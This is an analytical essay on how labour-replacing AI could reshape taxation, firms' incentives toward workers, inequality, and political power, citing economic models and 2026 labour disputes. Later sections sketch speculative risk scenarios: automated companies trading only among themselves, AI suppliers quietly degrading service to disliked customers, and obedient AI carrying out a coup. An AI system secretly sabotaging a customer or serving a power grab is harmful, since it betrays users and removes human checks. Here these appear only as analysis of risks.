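Both accounts are about how parliaments began. Where every adult already has a vote, a majority can tax ten companies while paying almost no tax itself, as long as the companies can't leave and elections still decide who governs.

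### What could replace the tax on wages?

The main candidates differ in how easily the payer can escape and in whose cooperation the state needs to collect the money:

| Tax base | Who would pay | Main way to avoid it | Whose consent matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Everyone who spends, but increasingly the owners of capital | Reinvest, or spend later or abroad | Sellers, who collect the tax, and the largest spenders |
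| Capital income and wealth | Owners of companies, data centres and robots | Invest in another country | Mobile owners and other governments |
| Land and natural resources | Landowners | Attribute the land's value to what stands on it | Hardly anyone's, if courts and valuers do their work |
| AI use | Buyers of AI services | Run a model privately, or underreport its use | AI companies and cloud providers |

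Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become a main source of revenue in a first stage, when AI has displaced workers but people still do most of the consuming. Most countries already have such a tax, so it would be easy to collect. But it would raise new money only from people with income beyond what the state pays them, and by then these would mostly be owners of capital. If the state pays each citizen $30,000 a year and takes back 20% when they spend it, it has in effect paid them $24,000.

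Owners of capital can delay paying a consumption tax by putting off spending. At a 20% rate, an owner who earns $1 billion, spends $50 million and reinvests the rest would pay $10 million, or 1% of income. Trammell and Patel reply that every dollar invested will eventually be consumed, and so taxed. They add that this works only if the state can commit to a rate, since the rich may otherwise delay spending until taxes are low. In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, autonomous AI systems consume much of their own output, and a tax on human consumption would no longer raise enough revenue.

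A tax on capital covers income that owners reinvest. Trammell and Patel favour one that rises steeply with wealth and applies worldwide, because a country that imposed it alone would drive investment away. They expect full automation to make this problem worse. If capital earns 5% a year and an investor sends all new investment to a country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the one that raised its rate after about a decade. At a return of 100%, it takes a year. Robot factories could also be built in places with no skilled workers, or even in international waters and space. Owners of existing data centres can move their investment elsewhere when the chips need replacing.

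Governments have sometimes beaten tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. That worked partly because a haven with few people has a small economy. Trammell and Patel warn that if production no longer needed workers, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the countries that wanted to punish it. They hope AI will also make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they call that hope tenuous.

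A narrower tax on AI companies' profits may raise too little at first to help the first people who lose out. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an AI monopoly whose early profits are too small to compensate the workers it displaces. The government therefore also has to tax the engineers and others who build AI, whose wages rise faster than GDP. Later, the monopoly's profits grow large enough to fund the compensation alone. The model assumes that many workers remain irreplaceable, so it describes the transition to labour-replacing AI better than the economy that would follow.

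Land, by contrast, can't be moved abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of it, but it earns too little to fund governments. A landlord who can rent out an acre for $100 a year will give it up if the tax is $110, so the tax can't exceed the rent. Natural resources currently earn about 5% of world income, and taxing away all of that would replace only about a seventh of what rich countries' governments collect. Urban land would add to this, though much of its value comes from being near other people and businesses. *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a summary by advocates of land taxes, extends the same principle to other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum and unique datasets.

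By Bates and Lien's reasoning, landowners would also get less in return for their taxes than any other taxpayers, because they can't move their land to avoid a tax. Economists like taxes that nobody can escape, but a government that relied on one would have to please almost nobody to keep the revenue coming, much like a government that relies on oil.

*Position* proposes a fourth candidate, a token tax. A token is the unit, often a piece of a word, in which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 it bills a customer. The revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without data centres would get some too. Because AI companies can misreport usage, the cloud provider would check their counts, apply a standard rate if that failed, and inspect the model itself as a last resort.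 How to tax models that people run on their own hardware remains unsolved.

The proposal exempts AI that businesses use to produce something else. This follows Korinek and Lockwood, who urge governments in their summary, *The future of tax policy* (2026), to distinguish final AI services from productive investment. The exemption avoids discouraging investment, but it works against one of the motives in *Position*, which is to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. The insurer that replaced twenty clerks with $200,000 of AI would pay no token tax, whereas a 30% tax on the clerks' wages had raised $300,000 a year. Even without the exemption, a 10% token tax would raise only $20,000, and matching the lost revenue would take a rate of 150%.

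Taxing the insurer's higher profits would raise more. A 15% tax on the $800,000 it saves would yield $120,000. A tax on AI use looks like a supplement, though it may be worth having for countries that can't tax the owners' profits. It would also make the treasury depend on the companies that count the tokens.

### When a tax on capital slows growth

Taxing capital already discourages saving, but the damage is limited while the economy needs workers. Less saving means fewer machines per worker and lower output, but long-run growth still comes mainly from better technology. Once capital is nearly the only input, machines make more machines, and the growth rate depends on how much of their income capital owners reinvest. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would then do far more harm than it does now.

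Suppose capital earns 20% a year, owners reinvest 80% of what they keep, and the government spends all its revenue on services. Without a tax, the economy grows by 16% a year. A 25% tax on capital income reduces growth to 12%, and a 50% tax reduces it to 8%. At first the 50% tax raises twice as much money. After about 19 years the 25% tax raises more, because the economy is by then more than twice as large as it would be under the 50% tax.

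Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem. Taking more from a growing stock now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people care about the future compared with the present.

The objection is a good argument against very high rates, but a weak one against taxing capital at all. An economy that grows by 8% a year doubles in nine years, and people who have lost their wages need an income during those years. The government can also reduce the slowdown by reinvesting part of the revenue. Competition between states is a harder problem. After two decades, a country that chose the 50% rate would have an economy half the size of that of an initially equal neighbour with the 25% rate, and it might fear for its security.

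Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances especially heavily. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent had they lived as long as they planned. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than taxing money people expect to spend. In their simplest model, a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving at all. But if the largest investors earn the highest returns, this tax would still let ownership concentrate without limit, and revenue would come to depend on when a handful of people spend their money.

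## Why would firms care about people they do not need to hire?

A company answers to its owners, whereas a government still has to answer to voters even if it can no longer tax wages. A company does things for its workers mostly because it needs something from them.

### What employers buy with good treatment

The most familiar reason is competition for staff. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* gives the example of Silicon Valley companies that did their engineers' laundry. The companies didn't expect this to raise revenue, but it might stop an engineer from leaving for a rival. Workers can also gain bargaining power by comparing their pay with a rival's. When the AI boom enriched South Korea's makers of memory chips, SK Hynix set aside 10% of its annual operating profit for staff bonuses. Workers at Samsung Electronics resented the difference in bonuses, and their union grew from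 about 6,300 members in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026).

Firms sometimes pay more than they need to fill their vacancies. In 1914 Henry Ford more than doubled his workers' basic pay, to $5 a day, after so many quit the assembly line that he was hiring more than three times his workforce every year. Economists call this kind of pay an efficiency wage. It makes the job worth keeping, so people stay longer and work harder for fear of losing it.

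The size of the premium depends on how much a worker would lose if dismissed. If a clerk on $50,000 could find another job at $45,000 next week, she would lose $5,000 a year. If the search would take six months, she would also lose $22,500 in pay while looking, so the insurer could trim her salary and still get the same effort. Blanchflower and Oswald found lower wages where unemployment was higher in more than a dozen countries, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) note in *The AI Layoff Trap*. AI could therefore hold down the pay of people whose jobs it can't do by putting others out of work.

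All of these reasons disappear with the job, and so does the fear of a strike. Employment law offers limited help because it protects people who have jobs and rarely requires anyone to create one. The American WARN Act of 1988 requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) notes that Congress designed such laws for factory closures, and a firm that just stops hiring doesn't have to notify anyone.

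Even if it has no staff, a company that sells to the public has to avoid offending its customers and obey laws on pollution and product safety. These constraints give it a reason not to harm people, but hardly any reason to make them more skilled or better paid.

### Training for jobs that may not last

The Victorian ironmaster James Kitson complained that other firms would reap the benefit of his schools. That is the main obstacle to training by employers, but firms still train people when they can keep part of the gain. Suppose a $20,000 course would let a clerk at an insurer produce $12,000 more a year, and the insurer would have to raise her annual pay by $5,000 to keep her. It would gain $7,000 a year and recover the cost of the course in just under three years. If its managers expect AI to take over her work in two years, they would lose $6,000 on the course, so they cancel it now.

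This is anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms or families stop building a skill because they expect AI to replace it. Families have to look much further ahead than firms, since a student who started a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030 and then need years of higher pay to recover the cost. The forecast alone is enough to reduce this investment, as it is with a treasury's spending on schools, even if AI never becomes able to do the work.

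Junior jobs can also disappear without any forecast. A trainee's routine work normally pays for part of the training. If a junior costs $50,000 a year and does work worth $40,000, the insurer loses $10,000 a year while she learns and earns it back once she is experienced. If AI can do the same work for $10,000, the loss on the junior rises to $40,000 a year. The insurer may then stop hiring juniors and hope to poach the senior staff it still needs from firms that keep training them. If every firm does this, there will eventually be no experienced staff left to hire.

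Entry-level vacancies have fallen in the industries that use AI most, which fits both explanations, though the pandemic hiring spree may also have contributed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite early research that found entry-level workers were disproportionately harmed. But vacancy figures don't measure how much firms spend on training the juniors they do hire, so they are weak evidence that firms are investing less in skills rather than just offering fewer jobs.

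Enrolment in American computer science programmes fell in 2026, which is closer to a test of expectations because students choose with future jobs in mind. But students may have picked other subjects simply because they saw recent graduates struggling to find work, whatever they expected of AI. Stricter visa rules may also have kept some foreign students away. Enrolment slumped after the dot-com crash too, before AI could write useful programs, and later recovered. The case for anticipatory disinvestment would be stronger if students were also avoiding other subjects that AI threatens, such as accounting, in places where graduates still found jobs easily.

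If a mistaken forecast drives students away from programming, the resulting shortage of programmers raises pay and attracts students back, which partly corrects the mistake. But the shortage also gives firms another reason to automate programming, which could help make the forecast come true.

### What Hyundai's workers won

Hyundai Motor owns Boston Dynamics, which develops the humanoid robot Atlas. Hyundai plans to use Atlas at its factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028, and later at its other plants. In June 2026, more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 union members in South Korea voted to strike. They wanted a guarantee that new technology would not eliminate jobs or worsen working conditions, as well as a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

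The union began partial stoppages in July and held its first full-day strike in ten years on 21 August. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports industry sources' estimate that Hyundai lost production of 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) gives the company's own lower estimate of more than 1 trillion won, but even a loss of that size shows that Hyundai still badly needed these workers.

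Hyundai's unionized workers got a rise of 100,000 won in monthly base pay, a bonus of four months' wages and 12.7 million won each in cash, according to The Korea Times' *Unionized workers at Hyundai Motor accept wage deal* (2026). For 40,000 union members, the cash alone comes to about 500 billion won. Hyundai will also raise the retirement age from 60 to 65 if the law changes, and hire 500 technical workers by 2028, or about one for every 80 union members.

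The union got much less on AI. According to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), the two sides agreed to discuss employment when the company starts new businesses. Hyundai also promised to share information about new projects, but neither commitment prevents it from replacing workers with robots.

The company had good reason to settle on those terms, because it pays a cash bonus once, whereas a job guarantee would cost it more every year as robots improved. It may also expect to bargain from a stronger position later. If robots could keep half its production going, it would lose about 27,600 vehicles in a stoppage of the same length. Some members may have preferred the money to a stronger promise about jobs, but the 61.55% vote for the deal doesn't show whether they did.

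Other unions have won firmer rules about AI. At ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, the contract requires AI to support workers, not replace them, and requires management to negotiate before introducing new tools. Reporters at Politico took management to arbitration over inaccurate AI tools, and management dismantled the tools. Fortune (2026) reported that about 10,500 nurses at two New York hospital systems ended a strike early in 2026 with three-year contracts that included AI protections and raises of more than 12%. Hospitals can't run without nurses, so these nurses had plenty of leverage, but they will have to bargain again when the contracts expire. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studied three union agreements covering about 30,000 workers, thinks labour leaders may need help designing lasting protection against job losses.

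AI threatens office jobs most, and few American office workers have a union to negotiate for them. Axios reports that unions represented 11.2% of all workers in 2025, but only 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. The insurer's clerks would probably have to bargain individually.

### Can firms afford to pay their own customers?

Ford's $5 day made sense if it reduced turnover and increased effort. In a popular story, he raised pay so that his workers could buy his cars, but those sales could not have covered the raise. It came to about $800 a year per worker, and a new Model T cost roughly $500, so Ford would have lost money even if every worker had bought a car every year and the cars had cost nothing to make.

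The same arithmetic applies to a common objection to the argument about labour-replacing AI, that firms can't do without workers' wages because those wages pay for what firms sell. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a sector in which *N* identical firms decide how many workers to replace. Each replacement reduces spending on the sector's goods by

$$\ell=\lambda(1-\eta)w$$

Here *w* is the wage, *η* is the fraction of it that the worker recovers through a new job or benefits, and *λ* is the fraction of income that workers spend in the sector. The firm keeps the whole saving from replacing the worker but bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost sales.

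In a hypothetical sector of ten firms, each worker earns $50,000 a year. A displaced worker recovers 30% of that wage, and workers spend half of any income in the sector. Each replacement therefore costs the sector $17,500 in sales, or $1,750 per firm. If AI costs $35,000 a year, a firm that replaces a worker saves $15,000 and comes out $13,250 ahead. When all ten firms do the same, they lose $2,500 for every job they automate. A firm that held back would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and would have no savings to offset them.

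Knowing about the problem therefore doesn't solve it. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, though companies also have reason to blame AI for layoffs they wanted anyway. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove that a basic income or a tax on profits leaves the incentive to automate unchanged, because neither affects what a firm gains by replacing one more worker. A tax on each automated job would work if it equalled the damage to other firms, which is $15,750 in the example.

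These results depend heavily on the price of AI. At the $10,000 a year that Drago and Laine imagined, the firm saves $40,000 and the ten firms together gain $22,500 per job. The firms would replace the worker even if they could agree on a common policy, and even if they had to pay the tax. They may still automate more than is good for them as a group if each job is harder to automate than the last, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume in most of their analysis. But as AI gets cheaper, owners have less reason to regret the lost wages.

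Giving profits to workers would be no better. If a firm gave its workers an extra dollar, the sector would get 50 cents back in sales and the firm itself would get five cents. Even if people spent the entire dollar in the sector, the firms would have to supply goods to get their own money back.

### Saint-Paul's oligarchs

Some owners could nevertheless gain from a basic income if other owners paid for most of it. Gilles Saint-Paul, an economist at the Paris School of Economics, analyses this conflict in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025). He assumes that people buy goods in a fixed order, one of each, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. Anyone can make a good by an old method. For each good, a single owner, or "oligarch", also controls a modern method. This method costs less per unit but requires a fixed number of skilled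 staff, so it is profitable only if enough people buy the good.

AI then takes over the skilled staff's work. This saves the owners money but removes the skilled middle class, leaving everyone with the same basic wage. Makers of necessities still sell to the whole population, while makers of more sophisticated goods lose their customers. The owners control policy, so they can either allow AI and tax profits to fund a basic income, or block AI and keep the skilled jobs, which Saint-Paul calls "post-Fordism".

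With AI in use, the number of goods each person can buy is

$$j^*=\frac{l}{c_O(1-\tau)+c_N\tau}$$

where *l* is basic pay, *c_O* is the unit cost of the old method, which also sets the price, *c_N* is the unit cost of the modern method, and *τ* is the tax on profits. Suppose basic pay is $20,000, each good sells for $2,000 and the modern method makes it for $1,000. All the amounts in the table are per worker:

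| Tax on profits | Basic income | Goods each person buys | After-tax profit on each good | All owners' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 33% | $4,000 | 12 | $667 | $8,000 |
| 67% | $10,000 | 15 | $333 | $5,000 |

The maker of the tenth good wants no tax, because everyone can already afford it. The maker of the fifteenth good wants a tax of 67%, the lowest rate at which anyone will buy it. That maker would pay only $667 of the $10,000 basic income, and the other fourteen would pay the rest.

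In one case Saint-Paul considers, a single owner decides for all the owners. That owner generally chooses AI, with a basic income just large enough for people to afford the owner's product. But the state has to be able to collect the tax that pays for this income. If it can't take more than 50% of profits, people can afford only 13 goods, and the maker of the fifteenth good would rather block AI.

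If owners lobby instead, the winning policy is the one that gives them the highest total profit. Makers of necessities outbid the others, and the result is AI with no basic income. If popular pressure makes a high tax look inevitable, makers of necessities pay to block AI instead, while makers of sophisticated goods favour it more. Owners might also block AI if they valued staying in business for its own sake, since fewer of them would survive the change.

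Saint-Paul adds in a footnote that a ban on AI might be a more reliable way to support the middle class than a basic income. Owners can try to escape the profit tax that funds a basic income and let others pay. But if a ban means their factories can't run without skilled staff, they have to pay those staff to produce anything. This argument holds only if a ban is harder to evade than a tax.

The model is a good guide to which companies might support a basic income, though Saint-Paul doesn't test it against data. The change it describes is also milder than labour-replacing AI. Basic workers keep their wage throughout, so the owners of firms that make necessities can oppose redistribution without losing customers. If machines took over basic jobs too, those owners would also lose their customers, and more of them might want a basic income.

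### Selling to owners instead of workers

Drago and Laine expect the surviving companies to trade with one another and with other powerful actors. Cafe chains and marketing firms would shrink, while whoever owned land, power stations, chips and robots would do better than ever. Their customers would be states that wanted to control territory and rich owners who might want to colonise Mars or live in extraordinary luxury.

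This is possible in accounting terms, because everything an economy sells is income for somebody. If output is 100 and wages fall from 55 to zero, the owners receive all 100. Total sales fall only if the owners neither spend nor invest the money. Neither model can refute Drago and Laine on this point, because Saint-Paul treats owners' purchases as negligible and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set them to zero in their main analysis. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let some profits return as spending, the loss of demand shrinks.

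Companies already buy from one another on a huge scale to build data centres, but they do so because they expect to sell AI services, directly or indirectly, to customers who mostly live on wages. If those customers suddenly disappeared, much of the investment would be worthless and a deep recession could follow, even if owners' spending could support the economy later.

Workers also supply savings. Edhan and Hellman argue that automation could reduce the economy's need for people's work sooner than its need for their savings, which help to pay for more automation. Until automation can finance its own growth, a point they call "breakaway", impoverishing workers would slow it down. That gives owners as a group some interest in workers' incomes, but an individual firm has no more reason to protect the savings of other firms' workers than their spending.

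Companies might also stop dealing with people because people are slow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario called the Production Web, in which automated companies find it easiest to trade with each other at machine speed and end up in clusters that trade only among themselves. Countries compete to attract these companies because they bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. The paper gives no estimate of how likely this is, and the companies would still have human owners, at least at first, who could direct them to sell to the public.

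Which companies need mass consumers matters more to most people than whether an economy can do without those consumers. Supermarkets and phone makers would have the strongest reason to lobby for a basic income once their customers lost their wages, but by then they would have less money for lobbying than the companies that sold compute and electricity.

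## Would AI make existing wealth and power harder to dislodge?

Entrenchment is different from inequality. A society can be very unequal while its richest families keep changing, or fairly equal under a ruler nobody can remove. Similarly, a company that sells compute may be able to outspend every supermarket on lobbying and still lose its business to a better competitor. Newcomers have often beaten richer rivals because skill is hard to buy. Labour-replacing AI could take that advantage away by making skill easier to buy.

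### What money can't yet buy

Laine illustrates the limits of money by comparing the rocket companies Blue Origin and SpaceX. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded Blue Origin in 2000. Elon Musk had far less when he founded SpaceX two years later. Blue Origin had better funding for most of its history, and by late 2024 it employed almost as many people (11,000 to SpaceX's 13,000), but SpaceX has dominated the industry.

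Laine's explanation is that talent is hard to buy. Investors who aren't engineers struggle to tell which engineers are brilliant and which are only confident. Brilliant engineers are also rare, and many care more about a mission than about pay. AI would remove most of these obstacles. Once a few buyers had found an excellent system, everyone else could run copies of it, and the copies would work on whatever the buyer wanted. Instead of having to find promising founders, an investor could fund hundreds of start-ups run entirely by AI.

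The rocket companies are an awkward example, because Musk was already rich and put about $100 million of his own money into SpaceX. A rich founder beat a richer one, and good management may explain the result just as well as good hiring does. Laine's older example of the Wright brothers fits better, because they owned a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley's well-funded project in the race to build an aeroplane.

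A newcomer with better engineers might beat a richer established company, but it would lose that edge if both used identical AI engineers. Suppose each AI engineer costs $10,000 a year. A newcomer with $1 million could run 100 of them for a year, while an established company with $1 billion could run 100,000. The newcomer could still win where a good product takes one clever idea and a modest amount of work, since the extra 99,900 engineers would add little. Large companies also tend to avoid projects that would make their main product obsolete, and having more staff doesn't change that. The established company's advantage would be greatest in fields such as drug development, where success can depend on testing thousands of candidates.

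Laine's argument also depends on the best AI being for sale. If its developer kept it for internal use, neither newcomers nor other rich companies could use it.

Laine expects AI to end most of the ways people rise through exceptional work. He thinks human achievement in the hard sciences might end within a few years, and that a human thinker would find it hard to stand out among a great many AI-written ideologies. He thinks politics would change least, because voters probably want human politicians and politicians make the rules.

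### Fortunes that grow at different speeds

The rich can also pull ahead without outcompeting anyone. Piketty argued that they save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think falling returns used to limit this process, but would no longer do so once machines could fully replace workers.

Imagine two families with $1 million each, in an economy where capital earns 10% a year. One family reinvests everything. The other spends 30% of its income, so its fortune grows by 7% a year. After 50 years, the ratio between them is

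$$\frac{1.10^{50}}{1.07^{50}}\approx\frac{117.4}{29.5}\approx 4$$

The first family has $117 million and the second has $29 million. After a century, the first is 16 times as rich. The same gap would open if both families reinvested everything but the second could earn only 7%. Faster growth would widen the gap sooner. If capital earned 100% a year and the second family still spent 30% of its income, the first would be four times as rich in about eight and a half years.

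The second family is still comfortable, but a family that starts with no wealth and earns no wage is much worse off. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

They use Gini coefficients to estimate how unequal incomes might become. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If wages disappeared and everyone owned the same mix of assets, incomes would become as unequal as wealth is now. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, and cheap houses contribute nothing to automated production, so they would gain much less value than company shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, while the bottom half own 1%, which puts the Gini coefficient for share ownership at about 0.9 or higher.

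Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. A country would reach that figure if 5% of its people split all the income equally. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

The 0.95 is an illustration, not a forecast, and it leaves out taxes and benefits. If a government took half of all income and shared it out equally, the coefficient would fall to 0.475. The starting point of 0.42 is also doubtful. Trammell and Patel describe it as inequality before redistribution, but it is closer to the OECD's 2019 figure for the United States after taxes and benefits (0.395) than to its figure before them (about 0.51).

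Small savers could fall further behind if the best investments stayed closed to them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. When a company's value lies in secret technology, outsiders can't easily judge its worth, so the company may prefer to raise money from a few large investors who can inspect the technology. Trammell and Patel gave the example of Musk's AI company xAI, which the sultan of Oman could invest in directly but an ordinary American pension saver could not.

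That example was soon out of date. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic went public in November and set aside up to 20% of its offering for small investors, as Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. But the offering covered only about 5% of the company, so small investors could buy at most about 1% of Anthropic, at a price that already valued it at $1.5 trillion. The public can now buy shares in some leading AI companies, but private investors had already made the gains from the years of fastest growth.

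Large fortunes have usually shrunk because heirs spent or divided them. Scott Alexander notes that if each generation has four children, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the original fortune. He doesn't expect such division to solve the problem, because some rich people will have few children. Trammell and Patel think families will use trusts more often to stop descendants from spending the capital. In an economy without wages, an heir who spent everything could hardly ever recover.

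New companies have created new fortunes because founders and early employees own much of a firm while it grows fastest. If AI systems founded new companies, those gains would go to the systems' owners.

### Poor countries without a use for their workers

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Rich countries need new technology to grow, whereas poor ones can import existing machines and methods that make better use of their workers. Trammell and Patel, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that this catch-up growth would end once machines no longer needed workers.

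Suppose a rich country has $300,000 of capital per person and a poor one has $30,000. Today a company might build a factory in the poor country because wages are low there, giving local people jobs and skills. A fully automated factory produces the same output in either place. If capital earns 10% everywhere, residents of the rich country receive $30,000 a year each and residents of the poor one $3,000. If both countries reinvest the same share of their income, they grow at the same rate and the gap stays tenfold. Foreign companies might still build factories in the poor country, but the profits would go abroad, apart from taxes and rent.

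Natural resources would help some countries, as oil has helped the Gulf states attract American data centres. But resources account for only a small part of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Laine adds that emigration could become harder, because rich countries admit foreigners largely for their work, and he fears a "global caste system based on country of birth".

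The prediction follows easily from full automation, but it is little guide to the years before that. AI could speed up catch-up growth for as long as it needs people to work with, because it can make them more useful, as when a rural nurse has an AI system that can diagnose diseases. After full automation, living standards in a poor country could still rise if AI made medicine and teaching very cheap, but the country would lose its main way of catching up with rich ones.

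### From market share to political power

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho describes how a few AI companies might turn control of a market into control over governments. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences.

In one scenario, governments that want growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from planning, energy and data rules, help fund them, and protect their technology from theft. With state backing, these companies can borrow cheaply and buy up power suppliers, chipmakers and firms that use AI, until they control much of the economy. Louisiana's tax exemption for data centres and fast-track approval for gas plants are small examples of such government support, but the later takeover is speculation.

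Carvalho also expects AI companies to take profits from customers who have come to depend on them. The insurer that replaced its clerks pays $200,000 a year for work that used to cost $1 million. Once the clerks have gone, its AI supplier could raise the price to almost $1 million before rehiring them became cheaper, and the insurer would lose nearly all of its saving. But if a rival sold an equally good system for $200,000, the insurer would switch.

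AI companies could spend these profits on political donations and the media, as other rich industries do. A government that had lost its income tax revenue would also have to negotiate with them over what it could afford. Their most unusual power would be to refuse service, which is very similar to the power to strike that workers would have lost. If a newspaper, a political party or a country relied on AI for most of its work, the supplier could stop that work overnight. It could also make the system slightly worse for a customer it disliked, and the customer would struggle to prove it.

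This threat works only if customers have no alternative. Carvalho considered a scenario in which advanced AI is cheap, which he thought had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Small organisations could then run powerful AI on their own computers, and no company could cut them off. He still saw two ways for power to become concentrated. Governments might restrict powerful AI for security reasons, which would protect the leading companies from competition. Or the profits might go to companies that build popular products on top of AI models, much as Google and Facebook earned more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment.

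### Orders that nobody can refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that security forces restrain a government in two ways. A government can't do too much harm to the communities its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In August 1991, elite KGB troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

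This protection comes largely from the number of people who must cooperate. Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 people to carry it out, and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and only ten people are needed, that chance rises to about 90%. An order that needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail, although real soldiers don't decide independently. One refusal can encourage others, and fear can keep a whole unit in line.

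Civil servants can delay an order they consider illegal. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that replacing them with AI would remove this check in places where outsiders already see very little. Much of this work is secret, and government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data on how officials use their systems. Making AI reliably obedient wouldn't help, because an obedient system would assist the person in charge even if that person were staging a coup.

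*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons could allow for the kind of disobedience people are capable of. It also makes the unusual proposal that countries should insist on their adversaries keeping human control of their forces. But each country has a military reason to give AI control of its own forces, because AI can act faster than soldiers and may cost less.

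Automated forces wouldn't necessarily make every ruler safer. Laine notes that a coup would need fewer accomplices, but software could also enforce a chain of command more strictly than military custom does. He is unsure which effect would be larger. A president who had little to fear from a crowd might still have a great deal to fear from the official who administers the army's software. Power could then change hands without ordinary people taking part.

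Trammell and Patel suggest that people who weren't needed for production might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, which technology is spreading. They hope a society could give people enough of this power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. In a comment on their essay, Kulveit replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. He added that a state facing such a threat would have a reason to want a smaller or more tightly controlled population. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a government would gain more from restricting its citizens as they became more dangerous.

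### Surveillance and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest in Chinese prefectures with data on what local police bought. Police bought more facial-recognition AI after quarters with more unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest led to about 0.2 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might suggest that facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local rain, thunder and wind affect whether people protest. They checked whether weather that favoured protest had a smaller effect where police had already bought more AI.

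A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect on protests by about a quarter. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without AI made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other government departments. This makes it less likely that the result arose because well-run or technologically advanced places had fewer protests anyway. A year after buying the technology, police departments also hired fewer people, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

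The estimate for AI alone is fairly imprecise, and it was significant only at the 10% level in two of the four versions of the test. Police purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so some other local change could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think AI is the main source of China's political stability. Their study is reasonable evidence that surveillance AI can discourage protest. It is much weaker evidence about automated forces, because human officers still had to make the arrests.

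The study also found that spending on political control improved technology. Within two years of getting its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Such contracts also made companies three times as likely to start exporting.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents can move across borders and multiply, and a government can't imprison or frighten them. That might well trouble a dictator, but it would help citizens only if the agents acted on their behalf. A government could still arrest the people who ran the agents or shut down the data centres on its territory.

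### How today's owners could lose their place

Anthropic is a good reason to doubt that incumbents are already safe. Founded in 2021, it was worth about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, which implies that their shares were worth about $140 billion in total, an average of $20 billion each.

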